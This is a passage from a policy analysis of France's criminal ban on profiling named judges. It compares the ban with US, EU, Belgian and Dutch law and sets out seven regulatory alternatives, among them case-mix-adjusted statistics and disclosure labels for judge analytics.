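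His tables make the judges easier to identify. For each of the thirteen judges with their own model, he lists the city, the years of the first and last rulings, and the number of cases. One judge sat in both Caen and Lyon between 2007 and 2017, and another in both Pau and Paris. The state publishes judges' appointments, and few careers can fit either description. Caseload also helps identify them, because only these thirteen of the roughly 1,300 judges in the data presided over more than 300 rulings each. A family lawyer who worked on Réunion in those years would probably recognise the judge there immediately.

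Another table gives each coded judge's outcomes. Children went to live with their fathers in 13.6% of one judge's rulings and 27.5% of another's. To explain what they wanted to prevent, the ban's sponsors had given almost the same example, a judge who sides with women more often than with men.

If outsiders can identify the judges, the code words offer less legal protection. Under EU data protection law, coded data still count as personal data if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A prosecutor could also argue that the tables have the effect of comparing real judges, even if Zambrano did not intend that.

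Zambrano would have a good defence. An offence this serious generally requires intent, and he took care to keep names separate from outcomes. The thirteen judges' rulings also date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures would help few litigants today.

His defence is weaker on an earlier step, because he had to use the names to sort the rulings by judge so that he could study how individual judges decide. A prosecutor could call that reuse for a forbidden purpose even if nobody ever broke the code. But that reading would stop nearly all outsiders from studying differences between judges, and so would reach well beyond the dangers that the Constitutional Council cited when it approved the ban. A conviction therefore seems unlikely, though a cautious university lawyer might still advise against such a study.

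Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing less detail. Zambrano could have named regions instead of cities and left out the dates. But readers would then have found it harder to check whether the differences came from the judges or from local practice, which is one of the main doubts about his results.

An agreement with the Cour de cassation would be safer. Its documentation service already gives publicly funded researchers free sets of decisions and adjusts what it hides for each project. The court could replace the names with codes and keep the key, so that researchers never handled the names. But researchers would need the court's cooperation to study judges, even when the results might embarrass it.

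### What French companies sell instead

The Ludet group found that commercial publishers have obeyed the ban. Publishers told the group that hiding judges' names would make no difference to their business, since they are not allowed to use the names anyway. LexisNexis sells profiles of named judges in the United States but cannot lawfully sell such profiles in France, where it also publishes.

French companies forecast outcomes without using the judge's name. Predictice shows lawyers how often similar claims have succeeded and how much courts have awarded. Case Law Analytics models the range of decisions that courts might reach on the same facts. For an unfairly dismissed employee, such a product might show that most awards would fall between €15,000 and €40,000. Part of that range probably reflects differences between judges, but the client can't tell from it whether their own judge is generous.

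Doctrine is mainly a search engine for judgments and other legal sources. Newer companies use language models for research and drafting. The economy ministry's business department told the group that one of them, Jimini, saves lawyers 7 to 11 hours a week on repetitive work.

When the group asked what data they needed, some publishers ranked the parties' names well above the judges'. Without the parties' names, they can no longer link a ruling to the appeal that follows it. Doctrine also asked for lists of upcoming hearings, which would quickly show whether a ruling is under appeal. French judge profiles may be less valuable than American ones because judges often sit in panels, and companies also have little reason to lobby for data they could go to prison for using.

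### What the lack of prosecutions means

The Ludet group attributed the six years without a prosecution both to compliance and to undetected breaches. It credited the ban with keeping publishers away from profiling, but believed that others profile judges discreetly, partly to choose where to sue. It also noted that nobody really monitors compliance. It gave no figures for secret profiling, so its scale is unknown.

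The difference probably comes from the risk of getting caught. A company that advertised profiles of French judges would soon attract attention, and it could be fined up to €1.5 million, five times the maximum for an individual. A lawyer with a private spreadsheet might put the risk at one in 10,000, which makes the expected cost of the maximum €300,000 fine €30. The possibility of prison or of losing the right to practise also discourages it, but a harsher penalty would deter such a lawyer much less than a realistic chance of getting caught.

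The CNIL could in principle investigate and fine people without a criminal trial. The group described these powers but mentioned no case in which the CNIL had used them over a judge's profile.

### Proposals to hide the names

The Ludet group recommended, almost unanimously, that published judgments no longer show the names of judges and clerks. It also proposed hiding the names of companies and lawyers. It included lawyers because the national bar council opposed hiding judges' names but wanted lawyers treated the same way if that happened. Some witnesses who had supported publishing judges' names in 2017 had since changed their minds, citing threats against judges, more powerful AI and abuse on social media.

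The hearings revealed only one proven incident resulting from open data, in which holidaymakers confronted a judge on holiday about decisions they had found there. Most threats come around the time of the trial, before the judgment is online. The group acknowledged that it was acting mainly as a precaution, because nobody can control how others use a name once it is online.

The largest judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), had asked for the same change. It reports winning 61% of the vote in the latest elections for judges' representatives (USM, 2026). In its May 2025 note to the group, it argued that the offence does not stop people from compiling statistics on named judges and sharing them on social media (USM, 2025). It feared that a criminal court's presiding judge could gain a reputation as lenient or severe, although the other judges on the panel change at almost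 every hearing. But open data could not yet have caused this problem, because the state did not plan to publish most criminal judgments until the end of 2026.

The USM also wrote that the dangers it had predicted in 2018, including forum shopping, had largely become real. Its examples all concern personal safety and privacy, and none involves a statistic or a litigant who chose a court. A parent at a school demanded that one judge justify an acquittal, but the judge's name had appeared in the press. Another judge faced questions on holiday about immigration rulings, which may be the incident the group accepted as proven. Several judges work under their maiden names to protect their children.

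The union's complaint about the existing safeguard is more convincing. A judge can ask for their name to be hidden if publishing it endangers their safety or privacy. But if the request succeeds only on appeal, search engines may still show the old version, and the USM says getting them to remove it is nearly impossible. Hiding names before publication would avoid this. In June 2025 the USM and UNSA-SJ, which represents court staff, jointly asked the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, to do so without exceptions (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). They pointed out that a new law against drug trafficking already let prison officers use numbers instead of names.

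The Ludet group also argued for hiding the names because publishing them now brings risk without benefit, since the ban prevents people from analysing them to make rulings more predictable. But the names still have lawful uses. A reader who knows who decided a case can read the judge's other rulings, or notice that the judge used to work for one of the parties. The Syndicat de la magistrature, the union that had defended publishing names in 2017, still did so, as did several lawyers' unions. They argued that judges whose names are public take more care over the reasons they give.

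The group replied that the names would remain public at the hearing and in the original judgment. But it wanted court clerks to hide names in the copies they give to outsiders, unless the person asking has a legitimate reason, which would not include reusing the information.

### Fuller judgments under contract

Hiding so much would make judgments less useful to publishers, so the group proposed a second, restricted channel. Publishers, technology companies and researchers could sign a contract with the Cour de cassation and receive judgments with some or all of the names and other details restored. The contract would limit how they reuse and share the texts, and commercial users would pay. The court ran a similar paid system before the 2016 act, under which it could check how subscribers used the data and cancel their contracts.

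The draft law attached to the group's report keeps the ban on profiling, so a contract would not let anyone sell a judge's profile. It would give the court a simpler way to enforce the ban against its customers, since a publisher that lost access to the texts would lose much of its business. It would not stop people from privately profiling judges using judgments they already have.

The economy ministry's business department warned that charging for the data would favour established publishers over new companies. Doctrine said it could accept a moderate price if the court could show how it had calculated the amount.

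In 2026 the government included the main proposal in a criminal justice bill. Article 10 would have hidden the names of judges, clerks and lawyers online and in copies for outsiders, but the Senate left lawyers out, according to an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale. In June the Assembly voted to delete the article. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement N° 26* that open data serves the public interest. Houlié (2026) argued in *Amendement N° 6* that removing names would make judgments harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law.

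A joint committee of both houses met on 8 July to settle their differences, according to the Sénat (2026). LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council approved most of the resulting law on 23 July. It is uncertain whether Article 10 remained in the final law, so anyone who plans to use judges' names from new judgments would need to check the current wording of Article L. 111-13.

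### The costs of the ban

Zambrano's study shows that the ban has not ended research on how French judges differ. But nobody in France can lawfully publish anything like TRAC's reports on individual immigration judges. Researchers could replace judges' names with codes and test Benesty's finding that judges treated orders to leave France differently, but they could not tell a person facing removal how their own judge usually rules. Some researchers have probably avoided the subject, but nobody can measure how much research was lost this way.

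The ban also favours insiders such as prefects' offices and large insurers, because it suppresses public profiles much more effectively than private ones, and AI has made it cheap to analyse thousands of files. Before the ban, websites such as SupraLegem could give these insiders' opponents some of the same knowledge for free. If the Ludet group is right that secret profiling continues, the ban mostly stops people who would have shared their results.

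In return, French judges do not face commercial rankings or lists like the American one that its authors withdrew. This benefits judges, especially any whom a bad method would have singled out, but we do not know how much pressure the ban has spared them. Researchers could anonymously survey lawyers on whether they keep records on judges and whether they would buy profiles if the law allowed it. The answers would give a first estimate of how much profiling the ban prevents and how much it only hides.

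## What does the law elsewhere say, and what lies between a ban and no rule?

An American legislature that copied the French ban would almost certainly lose in court, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people who collect and publish accurate information. The closest precedent concerns pharmacies' records of what each doctor prescribes. Data companies bought these records to build profiles of individual doctors, which drug companies' salespeople used to tailor their pitches. In 2007 Vermont prohibited selling, disclosing or using the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed.

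In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Vermont law limiting data mining for pharmaceutical marketing. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The law still let researchers use the same records, so it restricted speech based on who was speaking and why, and courts examine such laws closely. Vermont said it was protecting doctors from harassment and holding down the cost of medicine, but the Court found these reasons insufficient. Corn-Revere (2011), in *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical “Detailing”*, interprets the decision to mean that the government cannot restrict commercial speech for being too persuasive. On that principle, a state could not ban judge analytics on the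 ground that lawyers who use them argue too effectively.

A French-style ban would avoid one of Vermont's mistakes because it applies to everyone rather than singling out marketers. Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in narrow circumstances. But the French ban depends on why someone uses a judge's name. Under *Sorrell*, limits on using data for disfavoured purposes are likely to be unconstitutional, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Restricting use of prescription data infringes free speech*.

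Judges' rulings are also public, whereas the doctors' prescriptions were held in pharmacies' files. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from public court records. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), it overturned a newspaper's conviction for reporting on a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. Given that protection for reporting even confidential information, a state will struggle to punish a website for counting published judgments.

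Supporters of a ban would probably rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and accepted that public confidence in judges can justify a limit on speech. But that rule applied to the candidates themselves, not to outsiders who comment on judges. The three dissenters in *Sorrell* saw Vermont's law as ordinary business regulation. If their view prevailed, a state might be able to restrict the sale of profiles, but a ban that covered journalists and researchers would still be very hard to defend.

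### What Congress publishes about judges and what it hides

Congress has ordered the publication of statistics on named judges. Under the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, the federal courts issue a list twice a year showing how many motions each judge has left undecided for more than six months, with the names of the cases. The list also covers non-jury trials that have awaited a decision for more than six months and cases more than three years old, and judges face no penalty for these delays other than embarrassment.

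The list seems to work, at least in getting judges to decide sooner. The law professors Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found that judges decide a burst of motions just before each cut-off date. But the list rewards quick decisions whether or not they are good, and it does not adjust for the mix of cases each judge has, so a judge with several large patent cases will look slower than a colleague without any.

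A 2022 US law protects a different kind of information, the personal details of federal judges. In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas came to her home in New Jersey, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. Salas said the man had compiled a dossier on her family and knew where they lived and which church they attended. The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act lets federal judges have their home addresses, telephone numbers and similar details taken off government websites. It forbids data brokers to trade in them, and other businesses must remove them within 72 hours of a written request. The act exempts details relevant to a news story or other speech on a matter of public concern.

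Congress has thus protected the privacy of judges' homes while treating their work as public. This fits the evidence, since statistics have played no visible part in threats to judges. The Anderl Act does not protect judges from misleading tables of grant rates, but its narrow scope makes it much easier to reconcile with *Sorrell* than a ban on analysis would be.

### Judges' work as personal data in Europe

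The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including information about their job. A judge's grant rate is therefore personal data, even though the rulings it is calculated from are public. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes using software to analyse or predict someone's "performance at work".

Shefet (2020) points out in *Profiling of judges* that the GDPR does not forbid profiling. Anyone who builds a profile needs one of the legal grounds it lists. Few judges would consent, so the usual ground would be "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the profiler's purpose against the effect on the judge. A law firm that studies the judge in its own case has an obvious purpose and affects one person. A public ranking of every judge in a country would be harder to justify. A model that includes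 a judge's political views, as some American products do, would need a stronger ground, because the GDPR gives extra protection to data on politics and religion.

EU law partly settles how much protection officials get for their professional data. In *ClientEarth v EFSA* (2015), campaigners asked the EU's food safety agency which outside expert had made which comment on a draft. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was personal data even though the experts were acting professionally. But it ruled for the campaigners, because they needed the names to check for bias and the agency had shown no specific risk to the experts. The case arose under a separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, and the Court does not appear to have ruled on profiles of judges. Its reasoning suggests that a general fear of scrutiny would count for little compared with evidence of threats.

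It is also uncertain whether EU law permits a total ban like the French one. The GDPR lets countries limit some of its rights and duties to protect judicial independence, but Shefet doubts that this allows a blanket ban. He adds that EU rules on online services generally subject a company to the law of its home country, so France might have to accept profiles sold lawfully from elsewhere in the EU.

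### Belgium's version of the ban

In 2020, Shefet could find no other country with a ban like France's. Belgium passed one in October 2022, as part of a law creating a central online register of judgments. It prohibits the same kinds of reuse as the French rule but protects lawyers as well as judges and clerks. The penalty is a fine of €100 to €20,000, with no prison term. Downloading the register in bulk or processing it as a whole without permission is a separate offence, with fines of €250 to €15,000.

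Bar associations challenged both offences, arguing among other things that lawyers could no longer show how a particular judge tends to rule. Belgium's constitutional court (Cour constitutionnelle) rejected the challenge in *Arrêt n° 9/2025* (2025). It accepted that parliament could reasonably want to prevent forum shopping, a rise in recusal requests, crude comparisons between lawyers and public distrust of individual judges. It considered the ban limited to what was strictly necessary because it covers only identity data, and it gave weight to offenders facing only fines.

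On free speech, the Belgian judges drew on the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that judges must tolerate more criticism than private citizens but may need protection because their duty of reserve stops them from replying. They also cited a 2017 case in which that court let Finland stop two companies from publishing tax data on a huge scale, although the data came from public files. American courts would probably not accept that information open to the public one item at a time can be restricted in bulk.

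Part of the court's reasoning is weak. The court said the law may give journalists and researchers easier access to bulk data because they act as public watchdogs, whereas lawyers speak for their clients. But the profiling ban also applies to journalists and researchers, and the court did not explain why a journalist investigating a judge's record should face a fine. It also worried about software that finds false correlations, which is a reason to regulate bad profiles but not to ban accurate ones.

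The ban has had little to apply to so far. *The Belgian Central Register for judicial decisions* (Van Doninck and Van Der Haegen, 2026) reports that the register, due to open in 2024, is still not working. Van Doninck and Van Der Haegen also doubt that the download offence will deter anyone who can copy judgments one by one through a foreign connection. Some judges still want more protection, and the Belgian parliament is considering a bill to hide the identities of judges and clerks, on which the country's Conseil supérieur de la Justice has given an opinion. Luxembourg already hides the names, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats.

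The Netherlands, however, lets anyone reuse the judgments its courts publish online. The courts published 63,700 in 2024 and aim to publish at least 75% of all decisions within ten years. Until recently, their website also offered the entire collection as a single file. Van Doninck and Van Der Haegen use this contrast to argue that Belgium's download offence goes against European recommendations on open data.

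### The Council of Europe charter and the EU's AI Act

In December 2018, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, issued a non-binding ethical charter on AI in courts. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. CEPEJ distinguishes publishing judgments from what people do with them afterwards, and warns that statistical tools could push judges towards the average of earlier awards. It sorts uses of AI into four groups, from those to encourage to those that call for extreme caution. Judge profiling is in the third group, which needs more research first. CEPEJ was most favourable to giving judges detailed figures on their own work, for information only and for their exclusive use.

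That idea is hard to reconcile with Belgian law. According to Van Doninck and Van Der Haegen, the ban has no exceptions, so even the judiciary may not analyse named judges' decisions, for example to measure workload.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Its high-risk category for justice covers software that a court, or someone acting for a court, uses to research facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in arbitration or mediation. Software that a law firm buys to study a judge falls outside this category, because the firm is not acting for the court. The Council of Europe draws a similar line in guidance on its charter, which treats AI that does not affect the administration of justice as low risk in some cases. European rules have focused on how judges use AI, which is also the subject of *The Use of Artificial Intelligence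 in the Administration of Justice* (2026), and do little to address how litigants use it to predict judges.

A judge's profile could fall under the high-risk rules in two situations. A vendor might market the same product to courts, so that a judge could see how colleagues had ruled on similar facts. Or a justice ministry might use profiles to decide on promotions, and the act separately treats software that evaluates people's performance at work as high risk.

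None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

### Seven rules short of a ban

Legislators who want neither a ban nor a free market have several options, and most have a precedent somewhere, though often in another field.

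| Rule | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for whole courts only | Pressure on individual judges | Hides differences within a court | What French companies sell now |
| Coded data for approved researchers | The same, while research continues | Litigants learn nothing about their own judge | French court's agreements with researchers |
| Official statistics adjusted for case mix | Misleading comparisons | Needs facts that courts rarely record | New York's figures on heart surgeons |
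| Duty on sellers to state sample size and error | Overconfident customers | Leaves accurate profiles free for any use | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| Right of reply | Unfair damage to reputation | May draw judges into arguing about cases | French press law |
| Limits on use | Judge shopping and improper pressure | Motives are hard to prove | Sanctions on lawyers in Alabama |
| Free public access | Advantage of those who can pay | More people can misuse the figures | Dutch open data, TRAC |

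**Court figures and codes.** The ban already makes French companies follow the first rule. When it passed, Predictice's co-founder called it "a complete shame for our democracy", according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. Belgian law seems to allow court figures too, even for a single chamber.

Publishing figures for a whole court hides individual judges' records only if enough judges contribute. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of cases in a court that grants 40% of claims. Each knows their own rate, so the one who grants 20% can work out that the other grants 60%. Where one judge dominates, as on Réunion, the court's figure is essentially that judge's record. Statistical offices handle similar problems with business data by withholding any total that comes from very few firms or mostly from one. A court could publish figures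 only when at least three judges contributed and none had decided more than half the cases. The smallest courts, where litigants can best predict which judge they will get, would have no published figures.

Data that replace judges' names with codes show differences between judges that court averages hide, but someone has to hold the key linking codes to names and decide who may use the data. Belgium lets approved scientists process sets of judgments but still forbids them to profile judges by identity. An independent statistics office would be better suited to this role than a court with an interest in the results. It could keep the data on its own computers and check each table before release, which would also reduce the risk that judges are re-identified, as happened despite the US Sentencing Commission's precautions.

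American legislators could adopt both rules only for data that the government itself releases, and they could not stop a company from reading the names on public judgments.

**Better numbers.** Official statistics could correct for case mix by comparing each judge with what an average colleague would have done with the same cases. Recall the invented court in which Judge A granted 33% of claims and Judge B 49%, although A was more generous with both weak and strong claims. Together the two judges granted 19% of weak claims and 63% of strong ones. At those rates, A's 300 weak and 100 strong claims would have produced 120 grants:

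300 × 0.19 + 100 × 0.63 = 57 + 63 = 120

A made 132, 10% more than expected. The same calculation gives an expected 208 for B, who made 196, or 6% fewer. Multiplying the court's overall rate of 41% by each one's ratio of actual to expected gives adjusted rates of 45% for A and 39% for B, which reverses the ranking.

New York has published figures of this kind on named heart surgeons since the early 1990s, adjusting their patients' death rates for how ill the patients were. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found that such reports in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. That danger is smaller for judges who receive cases by lot, because they cannot turn away the difficult ones. The bigger obstacle is that courts have no equivalent of the measures, such as age and blood pressure, that hospitals record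 before surgery.

A cheaper option would be to require sellers to disclose the limits of their figures. For example, Judge Casper granted none of nine patent motions in full. A label could state the number of motions and say that the record is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0 and about 34%. The court as a whole granted 31% in full, so a lawyer reading the label would see that the judge might be close to average. Labels on forecasting software should state the base rate beside the accuracy. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions, and legislators could extend that duty to judge analytics without classifying them as high risk.

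In the United States, the Supreme Court has let states require factual disclosures in advertising, although a rule about the contents of a profile would face closer scrutiny. Existing false advertising law may already let regulators challenge some unsupported claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. A regulator could ask Pre/Dicta for the evidence behind its 86% accuracy claim.

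A right of reply would help judges whom a profile misrepresents. France has given people named in the press such a right since 1881, and the GDPR lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about them. But a judge who defends a low grant rate will soon be discussing cases beyond the published reasons, which the duty of reserve discourages. Replies would work best for errors of fact, such as a colleague's case attributed to the judge or a settlement counted as a loss for the plaintiff. The court's administration could send the replies on the judge's behalf. Government auditors in the United States already give agencies a draft and print the agencies' comments with the final report. American legislators could only encourage companies to publish replies, since in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates.

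Limits on use would punish the person who misuses a judge's profile instead of the one who compiles it. The Alabama sanctions for judge shopping did not depend on how the lawyers chose which judge to avoid. Misuse is hard to prove, though, because a plaintiff who picks a court for its statistics can always give another reason. Changing how courts assign cases avoids this problem because it works whatever the plaintiff's motive.

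Limits on use are easier to enforce against institutions because they leave records of their decisions. Belgium's constitutional court allowed court managers access to the new register only on condition that it plays no part in appointing or disciplining judges, according to the Cour constitutionnelle's *Communiqué de presse Arrêt 9/2025* (2025). A similar rule for US immigration judges would let lawyers and researchers keep using TRAC's figures but forbid the government to dismiss judges because of their grant rates. A dismissed judge could use the government's emails and the public figures to challenge the dismissal.

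A licence can also set limits in advance. When Britain's National Archives opened its free database of judgments in 2022, it let anyone read and reuse them but required a separate, free licence to analyse them in bulk by computer. A licensing body can ask what an applicant plans to do and withdraw permission later. But it can also delay or refuse projects that embarrass the courts, so applicants need a right to appeal to someone outside the courts.

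Free public access is the only one of the seven options that would narrow the gap between litigants who can pay for profiles and those who cannot. TRAC already provides it for immigration judges, and the Free Law Project, an American charity, runs a free archive of federal court documents with a database of judges. A free service could include the labels and case-mix adjustments that commercial sellers leave out, which could make misleading products harder to sell. It would also make judge shopping easier wherever plaintiffs can still choose their judge. Publishing the figures after a court has moved to random assignment would limit that problem. Before any figures could be published, most US state courts would have to record who decided each motion.
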